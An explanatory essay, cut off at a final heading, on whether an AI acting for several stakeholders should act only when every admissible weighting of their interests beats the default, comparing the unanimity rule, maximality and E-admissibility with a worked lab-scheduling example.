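# Should an AI act only when every admissible weighting of its stakeholders' interests agrees?

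## The rule and the problem it answers

Under the unanimity rule, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for several people takes an action only if the action is better than leaving things alone on every acceptable weighting of their interests and every plausible estimate of the probabilities. Otherwise, the system leaves things as they are and hands the decision to a human. The idea comes from the theory of incomplete preferences, the branch of decision theory that studies people who cannot rank every pair of options. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) traces the first systematic treatment to a 1962 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann.

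### One system, many stakeholders

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests an AI's decision should take into account. Developers have mostly trained AI assistants as though each had only one stakeholder. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find this assumption in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The usual data format has a single slot for "the user", and training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to one score. The team gave 26 models conflicting requests from users with different levels of authority, and even the leading models often failed to keep a stable order of priority.

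Actual use is wider than that. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should help society as well as the people it works with. Most of a billion users are never affected by the same decision. The problem arises when they share something, such as a calendar or a budget.

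People have a practical reason to let one AI system manage a resource they share, because it can do better than separate agents for each user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four test settings. In one, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible job value, while teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%. The single agent also did better in the other three settings. But the experimenters had set the value of each job in advance, so their score already depended on a judgment about how much each person's work should count, and nobody supplies those values outside a test.

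In a smaller version of that laboratory, three researchers, A, B and C, share a computing budget, and an AI agent may rearrange the night's queue of jobs. If it does nothing, the jobs run in their existing order. It can also leave the queue alone and ask the head of the laboratory to decide.

### Utilities, weightings and beliefs

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one stakeholder, by whatever standard the decision is supposed to respect. When the outcome is uncertain, people usually calculate the expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

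The default is what happens if the AI does not take the action in question, here the existing queue. A stakeholder's gain from an action is the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, so the default has a gain of zero. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder approves. They note that people commonly judge such proposals against a reference point of this kind, such as the system already in use or a previously approved policy.

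A weighting is a set of non-negative numbers, summing to one, that fixes how much each stakeholder's utility counts. The weights express how much each person matters to the decision. They also convert between utility scales, because the utilities of stakeholders A and B have no common unit. If someone doubled all the numbers on A's scale, halving A's weight relative to the others' would leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

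Economists have long argued over whether anyone can make that conversion. The economist Amartya Sen took a middle position. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he observed that the literature had dealt almost entirely with two extremes, full comparability between people's welfare and none at all, although people often make judgements that need something in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example: when Rome burned, did Nero gain more than all the other Romans lost? We can answer no without knowing the exact exchange rate between Nero's welfare and another Roman's. Sen's model therefore adds up weighted utilities, where the weights are known only to lie within a certain set. The members of that set are the admissible weightings.

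Probabilities get the same treatment. A belief set contains the probability distributions that a stakeholder, or the AI, regards as plausible. An admissible evaluation combines one permitted weighting with one permitted distribution and gives every action a single expected value. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a closely similar construction, combining r utility functions with s probability distributions to make r times s evaluations.

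Two options are incomparable, rather than tied, if some admissible evaluations favour one and some favour the other. A person may hesitate in either case, but only incomparability involves a conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with the runaway trolley problem. Someone who must choose between sparing their mother and sparing a thousand strangers may have strong reasons on both sides and no way to decide between them, while someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has hardly any reason either way.

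A single utility function cannot represent such a conflict because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It therefore assumes that a person can rank every pair of options, ties included, which decision theorists call completeness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that AI researchers make this assumption whenever they model human values as one reward to maximise, even though some values may have no common measure. Using a set of evaluations instead of a single function avoids the assumption.

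### The example in numbers

The agent has found three ways to rearrange the queue, X, Y and Z. The researchers have agreed only that nobody's weight may fall below 0.2. The table gives each researcher's gain over the default, then the weighted value at three weightings, with the weights listed in the order A, B, C.

| Option | Gain for A | Gain for B | Gain for C | Value at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Value at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Value at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Worst value |
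|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | −1 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Z | −6 | 9 | 3 | −1.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

Infinitely many weightings satisfy the agreement, but the agent only has to check the three in the table. The floor of 0.2 for each researcher uses up 0.6 of the total weight and leaves 0.4 to distribute. Giving all of the 0.4 to one researcher produces one of these three weightings, which are the corners of the admissible set. Any other admissible weighting divides the 0.4 among the researchers, so it is an average of the corners. Because value is linear in the weights (each weight multiplies one gain, and the products add up), an action's value at that weighting is the same average of its three corner values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Equal weights, for instance, are the mean of the three corners, and X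 is worth 3 there, the mean of 4.2, 2.6 and 2.2.

X and Y therefore beat the default under every admissible weighting. Z does not, because it falls to −1.2 when A has the largest admissible weight.

Y passes even though C loses by it. Only X would pass the Pareto principle, an older and stricter test under which one option is better than another only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Y passes the researchers' rule because A's and B's weights have a minimum. If the researchers had allowed every possible weighting, one would have given C a weight of 1, making Y worth −1. Each researcher would then have a veto, much as in the approval processes that Choo and colleagues describe. Pivato points out that Sen's approach settles more comparisons than the Pareto principle does, but not all of them.

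The corner test is standard in decision analysis. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) recommends it for groups with only partial information about how much their criteria should count. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) gives an algorithm that compares two options at each corner and reports either which is better or that the relationship "cannot be determined".

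Checking the corners shows whether a claim holds under every weighting, but it can mislead about what holds under only some. For example, X is not the best option at any corner, yet at the weighting (0.25, 0.2, 0.55) it is worth 2.45, more than Y (2.25) or Z (1.95).

So far the gains have been fixed numbers, as if everyone accepted one set of probabilities. Suppose instead that C gains 3 under Y if the night's jobs run on time and loses 5 if they overrun. At even odds this averages to the −1 in the table. If the belief set allows any probability of running on time from 0.4 to 0.6, and no other entry in the table depends on the jobs' timing, C's expected gain ranges from −1.8 to −0.2, and Y's worst value drops from 1.8 to 1.32. Y still passes, but it would fail if the belief set extended down to a probability of 0.125, where its worst value is exactly zero. The agent again needs to check only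 the corners, pairing each corner weighting with each corner distribution, provided that the set of weightings and the belief set both have finitely many corners and every permitted weighting may go with every permitted distribution.

### The formal rule and its two readings

Write uᵢ(a, s) for the utility of stakeholder i when the AI takes action a and the world is in state s, and write d for the default. Under a weighting w and a probability distribution p, the value of the action over the default is

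V(a; w, p) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ p(s) [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(d, s)].

The AI may take action a only if V(a; w, p) > 0 for every admissible evaluation (w, p). If no available action meets this condition, the AI defers, which means it leaves the default in place and passes the decision to a human or another authority. Deferring is narrower than abstaining, which means giving no answer or taking no action, whether or not anyone else then decides. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make a similar distinction in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The robot assistant in their model can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off.

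The phrase "act only when every weighting agrees" has a second, more demanding reading. On the reading just formalised, every admissible weighting must rank the action above the default. On the second, the action must be the best option available under every admissible evaluation, so that V(a; w, p) > V(b; w, p) for every alternative b, including the default. The first reading has the same structure as Bewley's theory in *Knightian Decision Theory*, in which a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The second matches the "robust option" of *Value of agreement in decision analysis*, which must be strictly preferable to every other option on the list.

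The two readings differ in the laboratory example. Under the first, the agent may choose either X or Y, though it needs some further way to decide between them. Under the second, it must defer, because no option is best at every corner. Y is better than X by 1.2 at each of the first two corners but worse by 0.4 at the third, where C has the most weight, so X and Y are incomparable. Z is far worse than both when A's weight is high. A small improvement to X or Y would break a tie, but it would not make them comparable. If X gave every researcher an extra 0.1, Y would still be ahead by 1.1 at the first two corners and behind by 0.5 at the third.

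The two readings agree when the agent has only one alternative to the default, but they can differ when it has more. If the agent had found only X, it could have acted on either reading. Once it also finds Y, the second reading requires it to defer, even though X is as good as before and Y is another schedule that beats the default on every weighting. The unanimity rule proper is the first reading. It guarantees an improvement on the default under every admissible evaluation, but not the best available choice.

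### What preference data leave out

To apply either version, an AI has to know where people's priorities conflict, but the data it learns from usually do not record this. Developers commonly show an annotator two possible answers and ask which is better. Benavoli and colleagues point out that annotators generally have to pick one, even when they find the two incomparable. A vote for Y over X then looks the same whether Y is better on all of the annotator's priorities or only on the one foremost in their mind that day. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this loss of information can also weaken an AI's reason to defer. These conflicts within one person have the same form as conflicts between A, B and C, because both involve several utilities and no agreed way to combine them.

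Researchers have begun to let people answer that they are undecided or can't compare two options. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a human expert give any of four replies to a comparison: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four replies sensibly keeps the learning problem convex, so standard methods are no longer guaranteed to find the best fit. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a learner that accepted reports of indecision needed considerably fewer questions to work out a person's priorities. Because the people were simulated, this is better evidence of how useful honest reports of indecision would be than of how reliably real annotators would give them.

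### Four answers to disagreement

With better data, the agent would learn that X and Y are incomparable, but it would still have to do something about the queue. The first of four main answers is the unanimity rule, which is to defer whenever the admissible evaluations disagree. It rules out Z and leaves X and Y open.

Another rule, which decision theorists call maximality, permits any undominated option, meaning one that no other available option beats under every admissible evaluation. X, Y and Z are all undominated, so the agent could choose any of them, including the one that the unanimity rule excludes. It could not keep the existing queue, because X and Y both beat it under every admissible evaluation.

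A designer can also pick one weighting and have the AI maximise the resulting sum. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with weights set outside the model, subject to fixed limits on who may overrule whom and who may see what. With equal weights, X is worth 3, Y about 3.67 and Z 2, so the agent runs Y.

The last answer is to keep the whole set of evaluations and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are 2.2 for X, 1.8 for Y, −1.2 for Z and 0 for the default, so the agent runs X.

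## The case for acting only on agreement

The unanimity rule stops the laboratory's agent from running schedule Z, although Z would score 2 points higher than the existing queue under equal weights. Defenders of the rule think such gains are worth giving up. Their case begins with the economist Truman Bewley's 1986 theory of how one person should choose.

### Bewley's theory of choice

Bewley wanted to make precise the earlier economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. Standard theory blurs the two because anyone who obeys its axioms behaves as though they had a single probability distribution. Bewley dropped the completeness axiom but kept independence, which requires that someone who prefers f to g also prefers a coin flip between f and h to one between g and h.

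These choices lead to a set of probability distributions, or priors. Independence means that only the differences between two options matter, so with two possible states of the world we can describe any change from the status quo by two numbers, the gain in each state. It also means that any average of two improvements is an improvement, as is half or double an improvement. On a graph, the improvements fill a wedge with its tip at zero. If the person could rank everything, the wedge would be a half-plane, and the slope of its edge would give a single distribution. Without completeness, the wedge can be narrower, the overlap of several half-planes that each have their own distribution. A change is then an improvement only if it raises expected utility under all of them.

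A preference of this kind does not settle what to do when two options are incomparable. If the agent may pick either, a series of choices can leave it worse off. Suppose it has scheduled X, swaps it for Y, and then swaps Y for a version of X that gives every researcher 0.1 less. Y is incomparable to both versions of X, so both swaps look permissible, but the agent ends up with something worse than X under every weighting. Bewley's answer is inertia, which means leaving the status quo only for something the agent prefers to it. An agent that starts with X would then keep it rather than swap it for Y. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) describes inertia as a form of caution, since someone unsure of being better off has no clear reason to move.

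Inertia is an extra assumption, though, and does not follow from the set of priors. According to a review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley's central problem was to define inertia precisely and defend its rationality, and he offered three versions. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, reached much the same rule from the opposite direction. He assumed that people favour what they already have, a tendency well documented in experiments, and derived a set of priors from that assumption. The same mathematics can therefore describe either careful reasoning or an ordinary bias. Ortoleva also cites an experiment in which people given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when offered one with known odds, so inertia can keep someone with the more uncertain option if they start with it.

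Bewley's rule also doesn't determine which option to choose when several beat the status quo, as X and Y do. Ortoleva adds a second stage to make that choice. In one version of his theory, the person uses a large set of priors to decide whether to leave the status quo and a smaller subset to choose among the alternatives, picking the one with the best worst case. We can do the same with weightings. If every weighting in the smaller set gives each researcher at least 0.3, the lowest value of Y is 3.2 and that of X is 2.8, so the agent runs Y. If it had used the full set for this choice too, it would have run X.

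The mathematics is nearly the same for a group as for one person. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the name "unanimity rule" by treating each distribution as the opinion of an expert, so that one option is better than another only if every expert ranks it higher. But Bewley's decision maker bears any harm from their own caution. When an AI system doesn't act, the harm falls on the people it serves, so its caution needs a justification that they could accept. Four arguments might provide one.

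### The guarantee

If an AI follows the unanimity rule, no admissible evaluation will rank the result below the default. This guarantee no longer applies if the AI defers a decision to a human who then does something other than the default. If the admissible evaluations include the one with the correct weights and probabilities, the result is in fact no worse than the default, even though nobody can tell which evaluation is correct.

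Engineers want similar guarantees before they replace a system that already works. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) starts from a baseline policy, such as the strategy a hospital now follows, and a model of the world whose errors stay within known bounds. Its method looks for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline that holds under every model within those bounds. The method can always keep the baseline, which counts as zero improvement, so it never has to accept a policy that might be worse.

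The comparison has to use the same evaluation on both sides. Suppose the existing queue is worth 10 under one evaluation and 20 under another, while a new schedule is worth 12 and 22. The new schedule is better by 2 under both, but a test that compared its lowest value, 12, with the queue's highest, 20, would reject it. Petrik and colleagues point out that even the baseline may fail such a test when compared with itself. The rule's formula avoids this problem by subtracting the default's value under each evaluation separately.

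Randomising can also extend the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action gains 1 over the baseline under the first model and 0 under the second, while another gains 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Neither has a positive gain under both models, but a fair coin flip between them has an expected gain of one half under each. In Bewley's theory, too, a mixture of two gambles can beat the status quo when neither gamble does so alone.

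In practice, designers estimate the admissible set from data, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability. *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) shows that, in a standard regression model, a suitable set of priors yields a range of estimates with the properties of an ordinary confidence region. Departing from the status quo only when all the priors agree is then much like acting only when the whole confidence interval lies above zero.

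*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to several outcomes at once. A technology company, for example, might want text messages that keep more users without costing more to send. The method recommends a new policy only if, with a chosen probability, it makes no protected outcome worse than under the current policy by more than a permitted margin. Each protected outcome works rather like a stakeholder with a veto. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the idea to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its procedure goes back to a single answer unless the data support an improvement, although the guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

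Requiring agreement also rules out good options when there is little evidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that guarantees of this type need a lot of data for every combination of situation and action. How many good options a system rules out depends partly on how well it uses its data. On real text-message data, Cho and colleagues' method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantee.

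A guarantee against doing worse than the default is worth little if the default is bad. Petrik and colleagues prove this for their own method. They define a policy's loss as how far it falls short of the best policy in the true environment. They show that their safe policy's loss is at most the default's loss or a quantity that grows with the model's errors, whichever is smaller. When the model is poor, the only useful guarantee is therefore that the hospital or company's loss will be no greater than it already was under the default.

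The effect on the laboratory depends on whom the default harms. Suppose a faulty job would block the computers all night, leaving the existing queue 100 points short of the best schedule under every weighting. The rule would let the agent act, but it would allow a schedule that recovered only one point as well as one that recovered all 100. Now suppose the queue is bad for A and B and good for C, and a new schedule would give A and B 50 each and take 40 from C. With equal weights, the change is worth 20. At the corner where C's weight is 0.6, it is worth 20 minus 24, or −4, so the agent must keep the queue. The guarantee protects C's favourable position however C came to have it.

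### Acting without exact weights

Anyone who uses a single weighting has to explain why one stakeholder's interests count for 0.37 and not 0.36. No such explanation is needed for an action on which all the admissible weightings agree. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that rough comparisons between people's gains are quite often enough for a decision.

Someone still has to choose the set of weightings. In the laboratory it depends on the floor of 0.2 under each researcher's weight, and someone could ask why the floor is not 0.1. But the verdicts are less sensitive to the floor than a weighted sum is to its weights. X passes whatever the floor, because every researcher gains from it. Y passes if the floor is above 1/14 (about 0.07), and Z passes only if it is above 0.25. Floors of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore allow and forbid the same schedules. The argument is strong only when the verdict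 holds over the range of floors that people actually propose. If someone proposes 0.3, the argument is weak for Z, because Z passes at that floor and fails at 0.2.

An AI system that builds its own set of weightings needs several such choices. *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*, a draft by Tanwisuth (2025), describes a system with several internal "experts" that score each action. The system acts only if every admissible weighting of the experts leads to nearly the same behaviour, and otherwise abstains. The draft suggests three ways to build the set, and recommends using them together: weight the experts by their past competence, weight them by how certain they are, or allow any weighting close to equal. Each has a parameter that controls how wide the set is, and a further threshold defines "nearly the same", so these numbers are as open to challenge as a weight.

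Tanwisuth's condition is also stricter than the unanimity rule in one respect, because it compares the behaviour that different weightings would produce. In the laboratory, Y has the highest value at A's corner, and Z does at the other two. A system that nearly always takes the option with the highest value would therefore abstain under Tanwisuth's condition, whereas the unanimity rule allows X or Y.

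### Mistakes that cannot be undone

People can often postpone an action, but they may not be able to undo it. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people treat as fact, contrasts a wrong figure, which someone can correct later, with a wrong action, which has already happened.

If a delay will settle whether an action is right, waiting is better than acting now as long as the delay does less harm than the expected loss from a mistake. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being right, and gains 5 if it is right but loses 20 if it is wrong. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 4, so acting now has an expected value of zero. If waiting a day loses 1, and by then the head of the laboratory will know whether the action is right, waiting is worth 4 minus 1, or 3.

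The calculation assumes that someone learns something during the delay and that the action remains available. If the head of the laboratory knows no more the next day, the delay has only lost 1. Delay can also be irreversible, since a night's unused computing time can't be recovered. Bewley's rule can look prudent in a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one, an example in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), but a patient who is getting worse may not have time for the doctors to agree. A separate dispute about deferring is whether the default deserves its special status.

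Even where the argument works, it supports caution only about irreversible actions, and the unanimity rule restricts other actions too. The rule treats reordering a queue, which the agent can undo until the jobs start, the same as deleting a researcher's results. A designer concerned mainly about irreversibility could require unanimity for deletions and a looser standard for queues. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, has a category for irreversible actions with serious consequences, such as an order that has grown from one item to ten. An agent can pass by declining, asking for confirmation, or completing the safe parts of the task and refusing the rest, so it doesn't have to choose between doing everything and doing nothing.

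### Justifying an act to each person

Contractualists judge an act by whether the people it affects could reasonably agree to it. On this view, agreement is valuable in itself, apart from any protection it gives against error. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, imagine them all negotiating for mutual benefit, and report the decision they would reach.

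The agent's justification to each researcher depends on which weightings are in the set. If the set contains every possible weighting, the agent can point to each researcher's own gain. With a floor of 0.2 on each weight, C loses by Y, and the agent can tell C at most that Y comes out ahead even when C's interests get the largest weight the group allows. C has reason to accept this justification only if C accepts the floor.

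Negotiators might do better by changing the proposal. Suppose that under Y, A could give C some machine time, which would lower A's gain by 2 and raise C's by 2. The gains would then be 6, 4 and 1, so everyone would be better off than under the default. An AI using a rule that only compares the listed schedules will not find this one.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, offers formal support for giving everyone a veto. Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required the rule to respect any preference that everyone shares, and to rank each pair of options using only people's views of that pair. If the group ranking must also be complete and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z), only dictatorships qualify.

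If the group may leave some pairs unranked, the result is an oligarchy instead of a dictator. *Arrovian juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) credits the first such result to John Weymark. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) gives a version in which individuals may leave pairs unranked too, and adds the condition that the group cannot rank x at least as high as y unless some individual does. With three or more options, the rules that satisfy all the conditions are exactly those that adopt whatever comparisons a fixed set of people all share, so each member of that set can block any comparison by not sharing it.

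The proof uses winning coalitions, which are sets of people whose support is enough to make the group place one option at least as high as another. Under the conditions, the same coalitions win for every pair of options. Suppose everyone in one winning coalition places x at least as high as y, everyone in another places y at least as high as z, and only the people in both place x at least as high as z. The group must accept the first two comparisons, so by transitivity it must also accept the third. Only the people in the overlap supported the third, so the overlap must itself be a winning coalition. Repeating this step leads to a smallest winning coalition contained in all the others. It has at least one member, because a comparison that nobody supports cannot win. If any member withholds support, the remaining supporters no longer include the whole smallest coalition, so they cannot win.

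In the laboratory, the smallest coalition could be A alone, which is dictatorship, or A and B, which would leave C with no say. Nobody is left out only if the coalition contains all three researchers, and the rule is then unanimity. With a slightly weaker independence condition, Eisermann finds more elaborate rules that let outsiders decide some matters when members of the inner group are indifferent, but each of those members keeps a veto.

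Endriss and Grandi rederive a result by Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman that limits how far a designer can extend the unanimity rule to reach more verdicts. Under Arrow's conditions, if the group must rank a pair whenever at least one person does, the rule is again a dictatorship. Avoiding a dictator therefore means sometimes leaving a pair unranked even when someone ranks it. Endriss and Grandi do not find the unanimity rule a very attractive way to avoid a dictator, which is understandable, since a person who likes things as they are can block every change.

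All of this applies to rules that use only rankings. Sen explains in his lecture that Arrow's impossibility disappears once a rule can also compare how much different people gain and lose. The laboratory's rule makes rough comparisons of this kind, and C has no veto over Y. The oligarchy theorem therefore supports the version of unanimity that admits every weighting, but doesn't directly support the version with a floor.

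### When people reserve judgement

So far, the researchers have known what they want. People who are unsure may still tell a planner something by hesitating. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each person a set of utility functions and suppose that the person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if all their functions do. Otherwise, the person may reserve judgement.

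The ordinary Pareto principle requires the planner to adopt any ranking that everyone shares. It does not apply when some people prefer a new policy and the rest cannot decide, even though nobody then thinks the old policy is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura's Pareto* principle covers this case by forbidding the planner to rank one lottery at least as high as another when no individual does.

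The planner also has a set of utility functions, and the theorem describes what that set must contain. It assumes that there are two outcomes which everyone, on all of their functions, ranks in the same strict order. Pareto* then holds if and only if, for every combination of one utility function from each person, u₁ to uₙ, the planner's set includes a function of the form

u₀ = Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ + β,

where no αᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. The constant β does not affect any ranking. The planner may therefore discard no combination. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown, each of the planner's functions must be a weighted sum of this kind, but the planner can leave combinations out.

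One direction of the proof is short. If nobody ranks lottery l at least as high as l′, each person has some utility function that favours l′. One of the planner's utility functions is a weighted sum of exactly those functions. It also favours l′, so the planner cannot rank l at least as high as l′.

For the other direction, suppose the planner has discarded a combination. A utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome, so we can picture it as a point in space. The weighted sums of the discarded functions form one cone, and the planner's functions, scaled up and down, form another. Because the cones meet only at zero, a flat surface can separate them. The direction perpendicular to that surface is also a list of one number per outcome, and Kurata and Nakamura add a constant and rescale to turn it into the probabilities of a lottery. Every discarded function gives this lottery a higher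 expected utility than one in which all outcomes are equally likely, so nobody ranks the equal-chance lottery at least as high. But all the planner's functions rank it at least as high, which violates Pareto*.

A new schedule would move the jobs of two researchers, A and B, to machines that are faster but less reliable. Each researcher is torn, gaining 2 if speed is what matters and losing 1 if reliability is. A planner who assumed that both care about speed would approve the move, and the ordinary Pareto principle would allow this, since neither researcher has a preference. Under Pareto*, the planner must also keep an evaluation in which both care about reliability. The move scores −1 on that evaluation whatever the weights, so an agent following the unanimity rule would defer. But neither researcher ranks the existing queue at least as high as the move, so the planner may not rank it that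 high either, and the queue stays only because it is already in place.

Someone who prefers a single weighting can reject Pareto* and still promise never to reverse a strict preference that everyone shares. Kurata and Nakamura show that this weaker promise requires keeping only one combination. The disagreement is over whether hesitation carries information that a planner must respect. It plausibly does when A has thought hard about speed and reliability and is still torn. The case is weaker if A has not looked at the proposal, but the formal model treats both kinds of hesitation alike.

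The theorem also does more to preserve people's doubts than to ensure that each person counts. It allows some of the αᵢ to be zero, so a planner who copied A's whole set of utility functions and ignored B would satisfy Pareto*. The group still needs a positive minimum weight for each person to keep B in the decision.

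## The case for permitting every option that nothing else beats

The unanimity rule favours the default, which can stay in place without beating any alternative. Maximality removes this advantage. When the evaluations disagree about which of two options is better, neither rules out the other, even if one of them is the default.

The laboratory's agent may therefore run X, Y or Z, even though Z fails the unanimity rule. It may not keep the existing queue. If Z had been the only alternative to the queue, the agent could have chosen either, because each is better than the other under some weighting.

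### Maximal and optimal options

The rule rests on Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Bradley shows in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that the optimal and maximal options are the same whenever the ranking is transitive and an optimal option exists. When some options are incomparable, there may be no optimal one. If X and Y are incomparable and no other option is better than either, both are maximal but neither is optimal.

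A maximal option always exists if the list is finite and "better than" never forms a cycle. If we start with any option and keep moving to a better one, we can never return to an option we have left, because that would form a cycle. Since the list is finite, we must eventually reach an option that nothing beats.

In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley applied this idea to sets of probability distributions, counting one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, calls this the natural extension of ordinary expected-value reasoning. Someone with one distribution chooses an option that no other beats, and someone with many can do the same if "beats" means having a higher expected value under all of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, says that any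 other rule that compares options in pairs by their expected values must sometimes prefer an option that at least one of the distributions does not favour.

The permitted options may be incomparable rather than tied, so a little more evidence for one of them might not settle the choice. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who can't tell whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. That person could reasonably remain undecided even if an open letter supporting a pause went from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000.

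They can still decide on other grounds. DiGiovanni suggests moral reasons that do not depend on total welfare, such as a duty to act against an ongoing atrocity, or limits on what anyone may do to other people. The laboratory's agent might run X because nobody loses by it, or Y because B's jobs ran late last week. Such reasons don't have to outweigh the weighted sum, because they apply only where the sum doesn't settle the choice.

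### Undominated, or best under some evaluation?

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a narrower rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if at least one admissible evaluation ranks it as high as anything else available. Bradley pictures the evaluations as a committee. Levi's rule permits any option that is a favourite of at least one member, while maximality rules out an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

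The rules give the same result for the laboratory's schedules because X, Y and Z are each best under some admissible weighting. To see how the rules can differ, suppose there are two admissible evaluations and three new options, P, Q and R.

| Option | Value under evaluation 1 | Value under evaluation 2 | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | permits | permits |
| Q | 0 | 10 | permits | permits |
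| R | 4 | 4 | permits | forbids |

Neither P nor Q beats R under both evaluations, because each is worth 0 under one of them. But R is never best, even when the two evaluations are averaged, since the better of P and Q is then worth at least 5.

Bradley prefers maximality because of a consistency condition. Someone who would accept steak from a menu of steak and fish, and from a menu of steak and chicken, should accept it from a menu of all three. E-admissibility violates this condition. R is best under evaluation 2 when the only alternative is P, and under evaluation 1 when the only alternative is Q, but the agent may not choose R when both P and Q are available. Maximality always satisfies the condition because it compares options two at a time. If neither P nor Q beats R under every evaluation, R remains permissible when all three are available.

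Levi also suggested that, among the options his rule permits, the agent should take the one with the best worst case. Bradley tests this with bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet t pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet u pays £3 either way, so the agent takes u. Someone then offers a third bet, v, which loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. Whatever the bias, at least one of t and v is worth more than £3 on average, so E-admissibility excludes u. Of the two that remain, t has the better worst case, so the offer of v makes the agent switch from u to t, even though it doesn't take v.

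Mogensen offers another argument against E-admissibility, which he calls the liberal rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. Mogensen thinks that a good rule should allow this wariness of unknown odds and that only maximality does. But as he says elsewhere in the paper, the two rules always agree when there are only two options. Both rules let someone who is offered one pair of bets at a time choose either bet, so the example does little to distinguish the rules.

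Levi's side has a good reply about R. If the agent can toss a fair coin between P and Q, the toss has an expected value of 5 under each evaluation, which beats R's 4, so maximality forbids R too. Bradley notes that the two rules coincide once the menu contains every lottery of this kind, provided the set of evaluations also contains every average of its members. Without the averages, maximality would permit an option worth 6 under both evaluations, because no lottery over P and Q beats it, while Levi's rule would forbid it because it is best under neither.

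Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Elliott Thornley won an essay competition with an argument based on this fact. Thornley concludes that people should avoid options that are best under no distribution and choose one that is uniquely best under some distribution. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubts that people have to prefer the coin toss and considers being best under one distribution very weak support for an option. Continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. An AI agent can easily generate a random number, so the dispute over R matters less for it than for a committee that would have to defend a coin toss in public.

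Clifton's complaint applies equally to maximality, and Bradley accepts a version of it. Suppose one bet pays £1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads on its next toss, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses are all heads. If the ten-toss bet also pays a penny whatever happens, maximality and E-admissibility both permit it, because if the coin can never land heads, it pays a penny and the other bet pays nothing. Bradley therefore treats maximality as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reasonable choice.

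### Mogensen's argument from cluelessness

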